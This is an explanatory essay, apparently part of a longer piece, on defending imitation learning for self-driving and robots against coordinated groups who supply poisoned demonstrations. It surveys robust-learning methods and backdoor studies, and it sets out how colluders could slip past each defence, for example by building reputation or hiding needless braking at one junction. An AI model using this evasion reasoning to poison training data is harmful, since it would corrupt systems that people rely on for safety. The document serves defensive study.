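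The researchers tested their method on four simulated robots that hop, walk or run, replacing the actions in up to 20% of 60,000 records with extreme or random actions. Ordinary behaviour cloning failed badly, but their method did nearly as well as if all the records had been correct.

The bad records were chosen at random, so it made no difference who had supplied them, but it does matter when the suppliers are a coordinated group. Suppose 210 drivers each supply 100 clips of one junction. Honest drivers pass through it at 50 km/h and colluders at 20 km/h.

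| How the operator fills 21 buckets | Colluders | Buckets with colluders' clips | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled clips | 10 | All 21 | About 48.6 km/h |
| Ten whole drivers in each | 10 | At most 10 | 50 km/h |
| Ten whole drivers in each | 11, all in different buckets | 11 | 47 km/h |

Shuffling the clips puts about 48 of the colluders' clips into every bucket of 1,000, so no clean bucket is left. Grouping the clips by driver confines ten colluders to ten buckets. If colluders reach an 11th bucket, the median is lower than the plain average of all the clips, which would be 48.4 km/h. If the operator assigns drivers to buckets at random, 11 colluders have only about a 5% chance of ending up in 11 different buckets. Fourteen colluders, under 7% of the drivers, have about an even chance of spoiling most of the buckets.

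The operator could instead shuffle the clips into 3,000 buckets of seven, as the rule for bucket size requires, and most buckets would contain no clips from colluders. This works only if the colluders supply few of the clips. If each of the ten drove through the junction 20 times as often as other people, they would supply half of all the clips, and shuffling would not help. Grouping the clips by person would still confine the colluders' clips to ten buckets.

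Even then, Liu and colleagues guarantee only that the model is close to the expert on average, across all the situations the expert meets. If a junction makes up a millionth of all driving, a model that gets it completely wrong adds at most a millionth to the average error. To protect the junction, the operator would have to calculate a separate median for it, and the result would depend on the group's share of the demonstrations there.

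### Estimating each person's skill

Knowing who supplied each demonstration also makes it possible to estimate how good each person is. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that an unskilled person is an expert who sometimes acts at random:

P(action) = ρ · P*(action) + (1 − ρ) / A

P* is the probability that a perfect expert would take the action, A is the number of possible actions, and ρ is the person's skill, between 0 and 1. With five possible actions and one clearly best choice, someone with a skill of 0.75 makes that choice 80% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The method estimates the expert behaviour and each person's skill from the recorded actions alone, by searching for the combination that makes those actions most probable.

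In a simulated obstacle course, one demonstrator was competent and nine acted almost entirely at random. Behaviour cloning earned an average reward of 0.18 out of 1, while the skill-based method earned 0.91. When the demonstrators were people of mixed ability steering a robot arm to put a nut on a rod, the skill-based method succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the best rival imitation method. It also ranked five groups of online chess players in the order of their ratings, although its estimates for the top two groups were nearly equal.

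Nine random demonstrators do little harm because they don't agree on an action, whereas nine colluders would. Suppose each person at a junction repeats one of five actions every time, and the method estimates skill for that junction alone. If some people brake and everyone else drives on, the most probable explanation depends on the share who brake. If fewer than about 42% brake, the method gives them a skill of zero and ignores them. If more than about 58% brake, it treats them as the experts and gives everyone else a skill of zero. In between, it learns a mixture of braking and driving on.

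Colluders could also earn a good reputation by demonstrating well in other situations. In three of their four experiments, Beliaev and colleagues gave each person a single skill level for all situations. A colluder who drove perfectly except at one junction would then look like an expert, and the method would treat the braking there as expert driving too. Separate skill levels for different situations make this harder, but the method has to learn which situations call for the same skill.

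### Scoring demonstrations one at a time

Newer methods in robotics score each demonstration individually and drop those with low scores. Many use influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how it would change if one training example counted slightly more.

In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) start with 10 to 20 successful demonstrations as trusted data. For each record in the training set, they calculate the direction in which it pushes the model's weights. They compare this direction with that of every trusted record and keep the highest similarity score, which is close to 1 if the two directions agree and below zero if they conflict. A demonstration's score is the average over its records, and they train the model only on the highest-scoring demonstrations.

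In a simulation with 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a can in a bin, 99.4% of the records this method kept came from successful attempts. For a simpler method that looked for similar records, the figure was 67.8%. With a real robot arm grasping bananas, the figures were 83.6% and 67.3%. In both tests, the researchers supplied the number of successful attempts, but a carmaker wouldn't know how many demonstrators were colluding.

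The averaging helps colluders who behave oddly only for a moment. If a 30-second clip contains three seconds of needless braking, and the records of the braking score 0 while the rest score 0.6, the clip averages 0.54. An ordinary driver with a slightly unusual style may score no higher. Even the braking might score well, since the method uses the best match among the trusted records, and some of those may show a car braking at a real stop sign.

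In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) judge demonstrations by results instead of by their resemblance to good examples. They let a trained robot attempt the task, typically 25 times, and record a return of +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. A demonstration's score is

score = average over all attempts of (return × influence on the actions taken)

If a demonstration made the robot's actions more likely by 0.3 in each of three failures and by 0.1 in each of two successes, its score is (−0.9 + 0.2) / 5 = −0.14, and it is a candidate for removal.

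One of their experiments resembles a planted trigger. A robot had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if the book was free and vertically if another lay on top of it. In the training data, the horizontal pull happened to occur more often in front of a white background. The robot learned this association and succeeded only 44% of the time when the background was white. The scores identified the demonstrations responsible, and removing them raised the success rate to 84%. This worked because the test attempts had the white background, but a coordinated group would keep its trigger secret.

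A method that scores demonstrations one at a time can also miss the effect of a group. If 60 colluders brake, 40 honest drivers don't, and the model takes the most common action, removing any one colluder doesn't change what the model does. Influence functions measure gradual changes in probability, so they would still attribute a small part of the effect to each colluder. But Agia and colleagues point out that their selection method ignores how demonstrations interact, which matters more when the operator removes or adds many at once.

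Later methods build on the same idea. *ATHENA* (2026) applies scores based on success and failure to a robot model that performs many tasks. *TUCO* (2026) records which of the robot's attempts each demonstration affected, so the selection can include demonstrations that help in different situations. This should help preserve unusual but useful behaviour.

### Tests with mistakes and tests with colluders

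None of these methods has faced a group of people who agreed on a plan. The experiments used the following kinds of bad demonstrations.

| Method | Bad demonstrations in the tests | Did they agree with each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy weights (Hussein and colleagues) | Random actions; opposite actions | The opposite ones did |
| Median of means (Liu and colleagues) | Extreme or random actions in scattered records | No |
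| Skill estimates (Beliaev and colleagues) | Random actions; less skilled people | No |
| Trusted examples (Lee and colleagues) | Failed attempts | Only by accident |
| Measured success (Agia and colleagues) | Poor technique, unreliable strategies, misleading backgrounds | In some cases, but not by plan |

The demonstrations with opposite actions come closest to collusion, because they all contradicted the expert in the same way. They were also the ones on which the entropy method failed when they formed a majority. Liu and colleagues prove their guarantee for arbitrary bad records, including those from colluders. Their experiments used false actions meant to do the most damage, but placed them in randomly chosen records, whereas a coordinated group would concentrate on one situation.

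### When most people are honest

The theory of learning from many sources deals with collusion more directly. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that N people each supply m records and that fewer than half of those people are malicious. The malicious people see everybody's data, know the training method and coordinate perfectly.

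If the operator merges all the records into one dataset, no training method can fully undo the effect of the collusion. When 10% of the people collude, the model has, in the worst case, at least a 5% chance of being wrong more than 1.4% of the time. This is true however much data the operator collects, and even on a problem that a perfect model would always get right.

Keeping each person's records separate does. For every pair of people, the operator looks for the model whose error rates on their two sets of records differ the most. If some model is wrong on 5% of Anna's records and 30% of Ben's, they are at least 25 percentage points apart. The operator keeps everyone who is close to at least half of the others and trains on their records. Anyone who passes this test must be close to at least one honest person, which limits the harm they can do. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,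 the extra error is at most about

1/√(k · m) + α/√m

where k is the number of honest people and α is the malicious share. For 1,000 people with 100 records each, a tenth of them malicious, this comes to 0.013. With ten times as many people it is still 0.011, but with ten times as many records from each person it drops to 0.004. The operator needs enough records from each person to tell an honest oddity from a false pattern, and recruiting more people doesn't provide that.

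These results apply only if the operator knows which records belong together. Tesla's promise not to link clips to a driver or car would rule out this test, the skill estimates, and buckets that keep each driver's records together. Grouping by account also helps only if one person can't easily obtain many accounts, as the people running virtual cars on Waze could.

The theory also assumes that all honest people's records come from the same distribution, as if everybody drove on the same roads in the same weather. Like the median of means, it limits the average error. If five of a colluder's 1,000 clips show needless braking at one junction and the rest are normal, those five can change any model's error rate on that person's clips by at most half a percentage point. Ordinary differences between two honest drivers could easily be larger, so the colluder can pass. The theorem still holds, because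 a mistake at a single junction barely affects the average.

### When most people aren't

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) examines what an operator can learn if honest people are in the minority. In general, the operator cannot determine a single correct answer. For example, if half the drivers pass a junction at 50 km/h and half at 20 km/h, with the same spread around each speed, the operator cannot tell from the data which half is honest.

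The operator can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is approximately right. Colluders can't change the result much if their data look like the honest data, and they form a separate cluster if their data look very different. The list for this junction would be "50" and "20". In general, the smaller the honest share, the longer the list may have to be.

A few trusted examples can then pick the right answer. The number needed is proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of 100 candidates takes only about twice as many as a list of ten. The chosen answer may still be imprecise. For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues prove an error limit that grows with one over the square root of the honest share, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the limit is about three times as large when the honest share is 10% as when it is near 100%. *High-Accuracy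 List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that trusted examples can't fix this imprecision, because they can only choose from the list, and studies how to make the list itself more accurate.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applies similar ideas to online workers who rate each other's output, when most of the workers may be malicious. The manager has to check only a fixed number of items, however many workers there are. If half the items are good and the manager accepts 10% bad ones in the final selection, the formula gives about 200 checks, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. But the method also requires about 160,000 ratings from each worker when half of them are reliable. The result shows what is possible in principle, but few customers would give that many ratings.

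### Locals and colluders can leave the same logs

Suppose 30 of the 100 drivers who use a junction slow to 20 km/h, although nothing is in the way. They might be locals who know that children sometimes run out from behind a hedge, or colluders who want to make the cars drive badly. If the colluders imitate the locals perfectly, the company receives the same clips in both cases. A training method that uses only those clips must treat both groups the same way, so it either ignores a real danger or learns to brake unnecessarily.

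The same argument ruled out a purely statistical defence against fake cars on Waze, where the attacker had enough accounts to match the real drivers. It also applies when the colluders are a minority, because the honest group can be just as small.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, use photographs to demonstrate the problem. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in a standard training collection and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier then tended to label a picture "cat" when they added a hat to it. The altered pictures are plausible, since somebody might photograph a cat in a hat. The collection also contained triggers that nobody had planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to other pictures could make a classifier label them "tennis ball".

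Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence against backdoors depends on an assumption. Some defences work only if planted examples look unusual inside the network, others only if the trigger is small or if removing the planted examples doesn't reduce accuracy. An attacker who knows the assumption can often violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which each additional example changes the model most. They acknowledge that a rare dog breed can also be a strong feature, because a few pictures are enough to teach the model to recognise it.

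Real groups of colluders make mistakes, and tests for accounts that keep acting together may expose them. But the argument implies that once a group imitates honest people well enough, the operator can make progress only with information from outside the clips.

### What outside information can settle

*Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) describes a method that compares each person's data with a small trusted set and gives less weight to people whose data differ from it. The method assumes no limit on the number of bad sources. In the paper's experiments, it did better than training on all the data or on the trusted set alone, for every type and amount of corruption tested. Each person's device can make the comparison and send back only the result, which would suit a company that doesn't want to identify the drivers it learns from.

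The trusted set has to cover the right places, though. If a junction appears in one clip in a million, a random set of 10,000 trusted clips has only about a 1% chance of including it. A company could do better by looking for junctions where customers' driving falls into two clusters, then sending a trusted driver to each junction.

That driver would show how most competent people drive there, but not necessarily whether the locals are right to slow down. A visitor who doesn't know about the children would pass at 50 km/h either way, and the company would take this as evidence against the locals. Trusted data can correct a group's false information only if the trusted people know at least as much as the honest ones.

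Traffic rules can protect a minority of demonstrators who are right. By Tesla's figures, 0.5% of drivers stop fully at stop signs, so a method that favours agreement would treat them as the bad demonstrators even though they are the ones obeying the law. A company can likewise reject clips of people running red lights, however many people did it. Rules are of little use when both groups drive legally, as at the junction with the hedge.

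Agia and colleagues show how measured outcomes can favour a method that only a minority of demonstrations use. A robot had to push a recycling bin under a counter-like opening. In two-thirds of the demonstrations, the demonstrator slid the bin into place. In the rest, the demonstrator first picked it up and moved it. Before the test, the researchers changed the distribution of weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The robot had learned only to slide and failed every time. After the researchers used the failures to choose which demonstrations to train on, it picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. Methods that scored the quality of demonstrations had marked down the pick-up demonstrations because these varied more.

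Robots can fail 25 times in a laboratory without hurting anyone. At the junction, it may be very rare for a child to run out. If it happens once in 10,000 passes, the company would need about 30,000 passes to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. That would take 600 days at 50 passes a day by cars with FSD, the rate assumed in the earlier junction estimate. Needless braking is easier to measure because passengers may respond by pressing the accelerator, but they would also do that if they didn't know about the children.

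Testers also can't detect a trigger from outcomes if it is absent during the test, as the red square in the racing game might be. Kalra and colleagues also tried a less conspicuous trigger, a patch of random noise. The model accelerated 80% of the time when the patch was present, but its normal score fell by less than 1%.

When none of this settles the question, the company can compare how bad the two mistakes would be. If missing a real danger is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the company should keep the braking unless it is more than 99.9% sure that the group is lying. This rule protects the locals, but it also gives anyone who wants to make the cars annoyingly cautious a good chance of succeeding.

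### The price for honest people with unusual habits

A filter that removes people who differ from the majority can do damage even when nobody colludes. Suppose 1,000 drivers supply clips, 600 from a mild city and 400 from a snowy region where people brake much earlier. The rule that Konstantinov and colleagues use keeps a driver only if their clips are close to those of at least half of the other drivers. Each city driver is close to the other 599 city drivers, which is more than half of 999, and stays in. Each driver from the snowy region is close to only 399 others, so the filter removes all 400. If 50 of the city drivers collude and drive normally except at one junction, the filter still keeps them.

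The rule is working as designed, because its guarantee assumes that honest people's data are alike. But the resulting model would have learned little about snow, and an overall test might not show this gap, especially if most of its routes are in the city.

Unusual data are often the most valuable. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features a model needs to handle new cases appear in only a few training examples. On one robot task in Agia and colleagues' experiments, removing almost any of the demonstrations made the robot perform worse, even those human judges had rated poor.

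Softer penalties reduce the damage. Konstantinov and Lampert's method has a single setting that controls how heavily it penalises differences from the trusted data. At one extreme, everyone's records count equally, and at the other, only the source closest to the trusted set counts. The operator tunes the setting on the trusted data, so the choice doesn't account for people whose situations are missing from those data.

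The company could also compare each driver only with others in the same region or town. People in the snowy region would then pass, because their neighbours drive the same way. But the 50 colluders, who are only 5% of the 1,000 drivers, might be most of the 80 who live near the junction. The filter would then keep the colluders and remove their honest neighbours.
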